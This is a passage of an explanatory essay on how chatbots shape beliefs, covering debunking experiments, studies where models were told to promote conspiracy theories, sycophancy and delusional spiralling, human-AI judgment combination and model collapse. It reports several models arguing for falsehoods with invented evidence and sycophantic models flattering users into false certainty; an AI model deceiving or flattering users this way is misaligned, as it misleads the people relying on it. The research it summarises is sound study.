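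Participants had a debunking conversation, read a fact sheet or chatted with the model about something unrelated. After the Trump shooting, the debunking conversation lowered participants' belief in their own theories by 7.0 points more than the unrelated chat and 5.6 points more than the fact sheet. After Kirk's death, the differences were 7.5 and 6.5 points.

New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that Cornell University described the chatbot as roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. The ratio is large mainly because the sheet lowered belief by only 1.4 and 1.0 points relative to the unrelated chat. On another question, whether there was a cover-up or conspiracy around the Trump shooting, the sheet had about half the chatbot's effect, and the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.054).

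The chatbot argued differently when it had fewer facts. Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump, and the chatbot relied less on evidence and reasoning than it does against old theories. It talked more about how little anyone knew and about the value of credible sources, and it asked more questions that invited reflection. More information was available after Kirk's death, and the chatbot argued much as it does against old theories, with somewhat more emphasis on the harm such theories cause.

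Participants may have learned some caution that outlasted the conversation. When a second gunman threatened Trump two months later, people from the debunking group had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the gunman would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, however, debunking had no significant effect on beliefs about a later attack on a Michigan church, although it slightly lowered general conspiracy beliefs. The researchers preregistered only the Kirk experiment, so its weaker result deserves more trust.

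### The same methods used to mislead

A model that can argue people out of a false belief may also be able to argue them into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. A model then argued either for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated check against web sources classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

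| Model | Rise in belief when told to promote | Fall in belief when told to debunk | Share of claims that were false when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

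Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a falsehood as away from it. In the formula from the first section, people's reliance on the model (*w*) was about the same in both directions, so whether their error grew or shrank depended on which side the model took. In the first experiment, large shifts towards the truth were more common than large shifts away from it, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more after debunking and 7% after promotion. But participants also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after promotion.

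People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, while frequent users changed theirs less. If that holds outside the experiments, experience with chatbots may protect people from bad answers but also make good ones less useful to them.

In the third experiment, standard GPT-4o was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This instruction cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In 14.8% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, the model did not argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it once it began presenting facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

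When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. A model can mislead with true statements if it picks suggestive ones and leaves out their context. The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers did not preregister this experiment and they compared its results with those of a separate sample whose members were about ten years older on average.

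GPT-5.2 did not need such an instruction. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried to in only 21.4% of cases and argued against the theory in 62.5%, so belief fell by 14.0 points. The three other models in that experiment also had their developers' usual safeguards, but they mostly complied.

Correction worked well afterwards. Participants who had talked to a promoting model learned that it might have lied to them, and GPT-4o, given the full transcript, then immediately rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before either conversation. But someone who picks up a falsehood from a chatbot at home would rarely get an immediate correction or a warning that the chatbot was unreliable.

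### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably post against it rose by 22.2 points.

Promotion changed much less. Posts in favour rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and by 8.5 points with Grok 4, but neither rise was quite significant. They did not change significantly with Gemini 3 Pro, and they fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2. This difference between debunking and promotion appeared even among participants whose private belief had not moved in the intended direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what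 they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation.

The posts matter to the slow loop because developers train models on public text, not on private beliefs. If people's real posts followed this pattern, later models would learn more from successful corrections than from successful deceptions. But nobody in the experiment published anything, and the average participant may matter less than a few people with large audiences. The Romanian news report *Chatbotul care răspândește teorii ale conspirației despre Europa* (DCNews) describes how the ratings company NewsGuard found American influencers sharing screenshots from a chatbot called Uncensored AI to support conspiracy theories. Three of them had a combined 3.4 million followers on X.

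### How training on approval rewards agreement

The researchers in these experiments decided which side the model would take, but in ordinary use the user's opinion can decide it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, trace sycophancy to training on human feedback, because users often approve of answers they agree with and spend more time with chatbots that give such answers.

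This can happen even when raters value accuracy. Suppose they prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one 70% of the time when both agree with them equally (odds of 7 to 3), and an agreeing answer to a disagreeing one 75% of the time when both are equally accurate (odds of 3 to 1). If the two preferences combine independently, the odds that raters choose a false answer that agrees with them over an accurate one that disagrees are 3 to 7/3, or 9 to 7, so they choose the false answer 56% of the time.

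Training a model to win such comparisons can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit. Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect when slightly more authors favor one answer than any other, because the model then gives that answer much more often than the authors did.

The user then gets her own opinion back in more fluent prose, perhaps with reasons she hadn't thought of. If she counts the reply as separate evidence, as the users in Qiu and colleagues' model do, she becomes more confident. She then states her opinion more firmly in the next message, which gives the chatbot a clearer view to agree with.

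### Measuring how easily a model gives in

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested whether repetition alone would make a model agree with a false statement. Digital Trends reported that they gave seven models 100 false statements and repeated each one up to 50 times in the same conversation. GPT-3.5 affirmed the falsehood in 12.3% of its replies, GPT-4o in less than 1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first, but by the fiftieth repetition it agreed with 18.

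Models gave in more often on obscure subjects, which had less information online. This is worrying for a belief loop, because users are also less likely to know better on such subjects or to find a refutation elsewhere. Argument worked better than repetition on one model, DeepSeek-R1, which affirmed about 1% of the statements under simple repetition and 22.2% when the researchers argued with it. However, its frequent sarcasm made some replies hard to classify.

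Other tests have found much higher rates of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement of 50–70% across a range of leading models. The Arizona test used statements the researchers knew were false, some of them obvious nonsense. A model can easily reject those and still agree with a user whose mistake is more plausible. No single rate of sycophancy therefore applies to every conversation.

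All seven models in the Arizona test are now old. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard asked current chatbots 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot pointed out the mistake. On average, chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. AI summaries from Google and other search engines did worse, but still challenged the false stories in most cases.

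These questions are closer to everyday use than repeating a sentence 50 times. But the test did not include a user who believed the story and kept insisting on it. Geng and colleagues' results for GPT-5 suggest that long conversations remain a problem for newer models.

### How a careful reasoner can spiral

Chandra and colleagues built a formal model to test whether a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. The user is unsure whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and she is more likely to voice one she believes more strongly. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 probability of pointing towards the truth.

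An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply supports whatever the user just said, and the chatbot invents evidence if it has to. The user then updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. At first she assumes every reply is impartial.

Each reply on one side multiplies the odds she gives that side by 1.5, since (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5. If she starts at 50%, twelve replies in a row on the same side take her above 99%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with anything, those replies contain no evidence, and she should still be at 50%.

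The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of all conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that invented evidence at random did less damage, because the user's growing belief did not influence what it invented next.

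Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less common but did not end them, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. When the user voices the falsehood, a sycophantic chatbot reports evidence for it whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial chatbot would report evidence for the falsehood 40% of the time.

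The next table gives the user's tipping point. When the user's confidence in the falsehood is above this point, the chatbot's next reply is more likely to support the falsehood than to contradict it. The table is calculated from the paper's settings but does not appear in the paper.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Tipping point, chatbot that invents evidence | Tipping point, chatbot limited to true statements |
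|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | none |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

Replies tend to correct the user below the tipping point and entrench her error above it. The same chatbot can therefore help someone with a mild suspicion and harm someone who is nearly convinced. Accuracy raises the tipping point, so fewer people start above it or drift above it by chance.

Chandra and colleagues also tested the effect of warning users that the chatbot may be sycophantic. An informed user estimates from the chatbot's replies how often it is sycophantic. She spiralled much less often than a user without the warning, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, the chatbot agreed so regularly that she noticed and stopped trusting it. When the researchers also limited the chatbot to true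 statements, spirals remained rarer than for users without a warning. For informed users, though, a chatbot that flattered them with true statements led to more spirals than one that invented evidence, probably because selective facts make sycophancy harder to detect.

The "ideal" reasoner of the title calculates perfectly, but in the first simulations she is wrong about how the chatbot works. If she is right about that and starts at 50% confidence, probability theory implies that she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most 1 of 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining risk may be small, but they point out that when a chatbot has a billion users, even one in a thousand is many people.

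The user in this model also gets information only from the chatbot, so no doctor or newspaper can correct her once its replies favour the falsehood. People who rely on a chatbot alone for long periods are closest to her situation.

### From experiments to everyday use

The debunking experiments reliably show that a model can correct people when it attempts to, but they provide much less evidence about how often models make the attempt. In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), Rand, who helped run all these experiments, says that information from commercial models is mostly good, but it is unclear how far the models will correct users they also aim to please.

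An ordinary chatbot could reduce or increase false beliefs on average, depending on how often it corrects them. Standard GPT-4o moved people's beliefs by about 12 points in either direction. If a chatbot corrected a false belief in three-quarters of conversations, as in NPR's test, and argued for it in the rest, belief would fall by an average of 6 points, half of what an instructed debunker achieves. In the requests from teachers that Richter and colleagues tested, chatbots challenged the myth only about 41% of the time. At that rate, belief would rise by an average of 2 points. This rough calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a chatbot that goes along with a myth does not usually argue for it with invented evidence.

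The conversations were also unusual. Participants were paid to discuss one belief for five to ten minutes, and the promotion experiments left out anyone already convinced. Everyday conversations may go on for weeks and return to the same idea many times. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant who began by using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but continued to spiral. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases. These cases show that spirals happen, but not how common they are, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended harmlessly.

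Perhaps the largest difference is that participants did not choose whether to hear the other side. In 2024, Costello and colleagues thought it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would seek out a chatbot that argues with them. Those who want agreement can now pick one like Uncensored AI. Rand says debunking chatbots are coming to X and Facebook, where they would reply publicly to people who had not asked for them. A believer can scroll past such a reply, so it may have less effect than a conversation that someone has agreed to finish.

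## Human judgment formed before seeing the model's answer

Someone who answers a question before consulting a model adds an independent signal, but someone who reads the model's answer first may only repeat it. Suppose a person and a model estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent, with mean zero and the same variance *s*². After reading the model's estimate, she moves a share *w* of the way towards it. If a third party then averages her answer with the model's, the expected squared error is:

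*s*²(1 + *w*²) / 2

If she answers before reading the model's answer (*w* = 0), averaging their answers halves the error to 0.5*s*². If she first moves halfway toward the model's answer, the error is 0.625*s*². If she copies the model, the error stays at *s*² because her answer adds no information.

Moving halfway towards the model's estimate still improves her own accuracy, because it gives her the average of two independent estimates. It does harm when someone else treats her answer as evidence separate from the model's, since hers already contains the model's. If a million people all move halfway towards one model's estimate, their average is only about as accurate as that of four people who never saw it.

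### Crowds that saw each other's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see each other's answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate six quantities, such as Switzerland's population density. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy but not for agreement. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing.

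Seeing others' estimates made the students' own estimates much less varied but didn't significantly reduce the group's error. The true value ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, so an outsider who consulted the group would have got a misleading impression of certainty. These students also became more confident than those who didn't see others' estimates.

The diversity prediction theorem implies that if the spread of estimates falls and the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. Becker (2018) notes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that a re-analysis of the Zurich data confirmed this, and argues that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's estimate.

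*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports such an improvement in a larger experiment. The 1,360 participants estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar. Some worked in networks of 40 and revised their first estimate twice after seeing the average of their contacts' estimates. In 13 networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in another 13 one person had far more than the rest.

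In the equal networks, the average person's error fell by 23% and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. In a control group whose members revised without seeing other people's estimates, the average person's error fell by only 3% and the error of the mean did not fall significantly. People who started further from the truth revised more, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's distance from their contacts' average, so accurate people had more influence on the result.

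The unequal networks did not reliably improve. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose when it pulled the group away. A chatbot that millions of people consult is more like this central person than like an ordinary contact.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-analysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how first estimates are distributed. The Zurich experiment shows how the distribution can matter. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, and the median guess was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644. Students who saw the inflated means raised their guesses, which happened to bring them closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues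 use this to explain a slight fall they observed in group error.

Everyone in both experiments answered alone before seeing anyone else's estimate. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* argues that this first step is essential when groups vote between options. Earlier experiments had found that groups chose better when people could revise an independent vote after seeing the others' votes. The paper claims that seeing others' votes makes groups choose worse if people do not vote independently first.

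### Doctors and models diagnosing separately

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined answers that doctors and models had given separately. They took 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. They then asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most probable diagnoses in each case.

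A program matched different names for the same disease and added up each diagnosis's scores. A diagnosis got 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the list's source. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

For example, suppose all sources have equal weight. A model ranks pneumonia first and a pulmonary embolism third, while a doctor ranks the embolism first and pneumonia second. Pneumonia leads by 1.5 points to 1.33. If a second doctor also ranks the embolism first, the embolism wins with 2.33 points.

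The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians. Even so, adding one physician's list to any single model improved the result, and mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. This was possible because doctors and models made different mistakes:

| Who missed the correct diagnosis | Share of cases missed | Who might supply it | Share of missed cases where they did |
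|---|---|---|---|
| A single model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
| A single model | 34–54% | Five physicians | 55–65% |
| One physician | 49% | A single model | 31–51% |
| Five physicians | 22% | A single model | 17–32% |

Models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. A second model was therefore less likely than a physician to make a different error from the first model's.

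The size of the benefit today is uncertain. All five models are old, and the best of them gained least from a physician's help. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they measured as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. No patient's treatment depended on the answers.

### When people decide after seeing the AI's answer

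*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, found much less impressive results for combinations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Like *d*, *g* measures a difference in units of standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

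The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people alone identified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. When the same experimenters asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

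A less accurate judge can still improve on the model's estimate if the two are weighted properly. If a person's squared error is four times the model's and their errors are independent, the best combination gives the person's estimate a weight of one-fifth, and its squared error is 20% lower than the model's alone. With equal weights, it would be 25% higher. Zöller and colleagues learned their weights from cases with known answers, whereas someone reading a chatbot's reply usually has to guess the weights.

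The problem persists with more recent models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the data may contain errors, but the pattern matches their earlier analysis of an almost entirely different set of studies.

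In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think the pessimism partly reflects how researchers designed the experiments. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, people had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable.

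When the AI explained its answers, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone if people got feedback (*g* = 0.30, though the range of plausible values included zero) and clearly did worse if people got none (*g* = −0.31). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain this result.

These analyses do not isolate the effect of timing. The diagnosis study had people answer first, but it also differs from most of the experiments in its task, its use of several judges and its calculated weights. A direct test would give the same people the same advice before or after they commit to an answer, and combine the answers in the same way.

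### Notes that opposing raters must accept

On Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, users propose notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. In July 2025, X began a pilot that also lets AI systems draft notes, though people still rate them. Raters read a note before judging it, but it appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

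In simplified form, the program that scores notes fits this equation to all the ratings:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Raters don't state their political views, so the program infers their viewpoints from who has agreed with whom on earlier notes. A note generally needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to appear.

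In a made-up example, the overall average is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 all call the first note helpful, and ten raters at −1 all call it not helpful. The equation fits these ratings if the note's viewpoint is 0.5 and its helpfulness is 0.3, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. A second note gets 70% approval from each side. Its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5, so the note appears. The real program also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings.

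This rule filters out errors that appeal to only one side, including those in an AI's draft, but not errors that both sides share. For example, teachers on the left and right could all approve a note that recommends matching lessons to learning styles. Training note-writing models to win good ratings would also reward notes that persuade both sides, whether or not the notes were true.

### Checking after a chatbot has answered

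Most chatbot users have no such panel of raters and must decide for themselves whether to believe an answer. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested how a chatbot's tone affects that decision, as McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news report. They told the 477 participants that the study was testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent one prepared question and got false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

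People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. For checking it, each participant had a small warning icon, a button they had to click before continuing, an optional button, or nothing. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it.

A warning icon therefore seems to be a poor substitute for checking. But people who chose to click may have been more sceptical already, which would exaggerate the benefit of the optional button. Because the chatbot's information was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement, so the results do not show whether checking would also help people keep their trust in correct answers.

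### Recording an answer first

The simplest way to protect an independent judgment is to write it down before seeing the model's answer. A doctor could enter a diagnosis before the software displays its own, or a teacher could note what she thinks about learning styles before asking a chatbot. Comparing that record with the person's later judgment also shows how much their view changed after they saw the model's answer. A developer or colleague who wants independent evidence can use the earlier judgment instead of the later one.

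An answer that a person records before seeing the model's reply is independent of that reply, but it can still be influenced by earlier ones. Glickman and Sharot's participants showed the network's bias even in answers they gave before seeing the network's answer. A teacher who has used the same chatbot for a year may write down a belief she got from it. Some judgments therefore need to come from people who haven't used the model for that kind of question.

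Answering first also takes time, and a guess about an unfamiliar subject may add almost nothing. Zöller and colleagues point to an arrangement called a hybrid confirmation tree, which saves expert time on easy cases. One doctor and a group of models diagnose a case separately, and a second doctor gives an opinion only if they disagree or the first doctor is unsure. For that opinion to be independent, the second doctor would have to diagnose the case before seeing the other answers. If the first doctor is confident but makes the same error as the models, no second doctor would check the diagnosis.

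Another option is to divide a task between people and AI. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together performed better, relative to the better of the two alone, in experiments that divided some of the work than in those that didn't. This comparison is exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. Dividing the work can also remove a check, because if only the AI does a part, nobody has an independent answer to compare with the AI's.

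## How much fresh human data a loop needs

An independent judgment improves later models only if someone writes it down and a developer trains on it. Much of the other training text may come from earlier models, and when each model trains on the output of the one before it, the rarest content disappears first.

Suppose a model states a rare fact once in every 1,000 statements on average, and a developer trains a new model on 1,000 statements sampled from it. The probability that the sample leaves out the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a fact ten times as common, the probability is only about 0.004%. If the sample leaves out a fact, the new model can't learn it from that sample, and neither can any later model that trains only on its predecessor's output.

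The idea of model collapse comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). In early collapse a model loses rare content, and in late collapse its output barely resembles the original data. The researchers trained each new version of OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the output of the previous version. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, performance fell only slightly.

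### Keeping the old data

Old web pages stay online when developers release new models, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data in each round with adding the new model's output to the earlier data. They used small language models and a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the error on unseen stories from round to round, while accumulating it kept the error steady or lowered it. Models trained on an equally large collection of purely model-written text still got worse, so the benefit did not come from size alone.

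GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping the first dataset, whoever wrote it.

The paper also proves a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If *E* is the first model's expected squared error and every round adds equally many data points, then after *n* rounds:

error when replacing data = *n* × *E*

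error when accumulating data = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*

After ten rounds, the squared error is 10*E* with replacement and 1.55*E* with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds (π²/6)*E*, or about 1.64*E*, because the batch added in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise adds *E*/*i*² to the squared error.

However, the sum also never falls below 1, so accumulating data keeps the error from growing much but does not correct it. Random errors in the first dataset keep their full effect because every later batch copies them. If each round had added new measurements of the world instead, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of *E* after ten rounds.

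### What counts as collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and model-written data unless the model-written share shrinks towards zero. Much of its apparent disagreement with Gerstgrasser and colleagues is about the word "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of the word in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

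Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect average error to rise catastrophically, since developers keep old data and are getting better at selecting it. The researchers do expect models to lose some rare content, though they don't know how much or how quickly. Developers may be unable to train on everything they have kept. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and Dey found that when models trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, performance declined slowly instead of collapsing.

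A model can lose rare content without the loss showing in its average error. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated pictures of faces in the training data, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

In a belief loop, the correction may be the rare content. Of the 112 papers on learning styles that Newton and colleagues examined, only one tested the idea. A model that lost that test's result would predict the other 111 papers just as well.

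### Missing answers and outdated ones

Facts also change, and then even a perfect copy becomes wrong. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, a single-author preprint, combines both kinds of loss in one equation. If *q* is the share of facts that the current model has right, then:

next *q* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *s* × (1 − *u*) × *q*

Here *f* is the probability that fresh data supply a given fact, *s* is the probability that model-written text passes it on intact, and *u* is the probability that it changes between rounds. The next model has the fact right if fresh data supply it. Otherwise, the previous model must have had it right, the copy must have preserved it, and it must still be true. Over many rounds, *q* settles at:

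*q*\* = *f* / (1 − (1 − *f*)*s*(1 − *u*))

With *f* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.9, the model eventually gets 0.3/0.37, or about 81%, of facts right if the facts don't change. If a tenth of them change in each round, it eventually gets about 69% right. According to the paper's second equation, which tracks stale answers, they account for the whole drop of 12 percentage points. The table gives long-run results calculated from the two equations with *s* = 0.9.

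| Supplied by fresh data (*f*) | Changing per round (*u*) | Correct | Stale | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 53% | 0% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 69% | 12% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 84% | 7% | 9% |

Without fresh data (*f* = 0), the correct share eventually falls to zero. To keep 80% of facts correct, *f* has to be 0.29 if no facts change, 0.43 if a tenth of facts change per round, and 0.65 if four-tenths change.

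These figures are not percentages of fresh text, because no single percentage is enough for every kind of knowledge. A small amount of text can supply common facts but will miss most rare ones.

Le tested the case without change on simple models that learned which words follow each other in *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*. After twelve rounds of training on the models' own output, the training text kept only about a fifth of the books' rarer words it started with. With 30% fresh text in each round, it kept about three-quarters. A calculation based only on word frequencies and random sampling predicted the results to within 3 percentage points.

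### An invented world of 2,000 facts

To study facts that change, Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each to one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned some people hundreds of times and others about once. Between rounds, each person moved to another city with probability *u*. In each of ten rounds, Le trained OPT-125m on a mixture of up-to-date statements and text written by its previous version.

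Some runs restarted from the original pretrained model every round, while in others each model inherited its predecessor's weights. The next table gives the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over rounds six to ten.

| Facts changing per round | Restarted: correct | Restarted: stale | Inherited: correct | Inherited: stale | All text fresh: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
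| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

Models that inherited weights added new facts to those they had already learned, so in a fixed world they outperformed models that restarted each time and trained only on fresh text. In a changing world, they also kept outdated facts. They still gave more correct answers than restarted models at every rate of change, but their lead shrank from 46 percentage points to about 17.

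Inheriting weights did not always help, even without change. In another test, Le trained OPT-125m on scientific abstracts, and models with inherited weights became worse than restarted ones at predicting rare words.

The equations predicted some of these results well. Le estimated *f* and *s* from the restarted runs without change, then used them to predict the runs with change. For moderately common facts, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points for correct answers and 1.5 for stale ones. The method did not work for the most common facts, which the models rarely lost, and it described models with inherited weights poorly.

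The largest model in these experiments had 125 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots have, and all the invented facts were of one simple kind. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but for only one round. Training on web pages that a model had rephrased did not worsen performance, but training only on textbook-style text that a model had composed led to notably higher error. Perhaps rephrasing a page preserves rare details that a model would leave out of its own text. It is unknown whether that would remain true over many rounds.

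### Why filters for typical text lose rare knowledge

Developers usually filter model-written text before training on it. One method removes a lot of garbled text by keeping the sentences to which a model assigns the highest probability. But a true sentence about an obscure subject can get as low a probability as a mistake.

When Le kept the more probable half of OPT-125m's output in each round, the training text had only 5% of its original rare words left after ten rounds. Keeping a random half preserved 57%. A filter that favoured rare words, tested on the simpler models, preserved more of them. But it also kept the errors around those words, which made the models worse at predicting human text.

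Low-temperature sampling has a similar effect. Suppose 10% of texts correctly reject learning styles and 90% accept them. If a model learns these proportions exactly and generates the next training set at a temperature of 0.5, only 1.2% of the new texts reject the myth. After another round, only 0.015% of texts do. Repeated rounds therefore remove the texts that could have corrected the error.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes an argument that collapse may affect marginalized communities and speakers of languages with little written text earlier than others, because models see less text about them. Filters that test whether a statement is correct can avoid this problem, since a true statement can pass even if it is rare.

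### Old data protect and fresh data correct

Old data can preserve knowledge that models would otherwise lose, but they also preserve old mistakes. An archive of teachers' writing from 2012 would keep the belief in learning styles circulating, and it would contain no evidence published since then.

Old data can slow correction. In a made-up example, doctors recommend one dose of a drug for ten years and then change it, and each year adds the same amount of text about the drug. Even if people write all the new text and give the current dose, the new dose takes another ten years to appear as often as the old one.

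Now suppose people write only 30% of the new text, and a model trained on the whole archive writes the rest. If the model gives each dose as often as it appears in the archive, the new dose takes more than 90 years to catch up. If the model always gives the most common dose, the new dose never catches up, because 70% of each year's text repeats the old dose. Developers can reduce this problem by giving recent documents more weight, but that also weakens the protection old documents provide.

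Recent text may also be wrong, whereas every fresh statement in Le's invented world was true. A teacher who writes a new post about visual learners adds recent human text to the web but no evidence about whether learning styles exist. Fresh data can correct a shared error only if they contain an observation that could have contradicted what people already believed.

### When people repeat what a model told them

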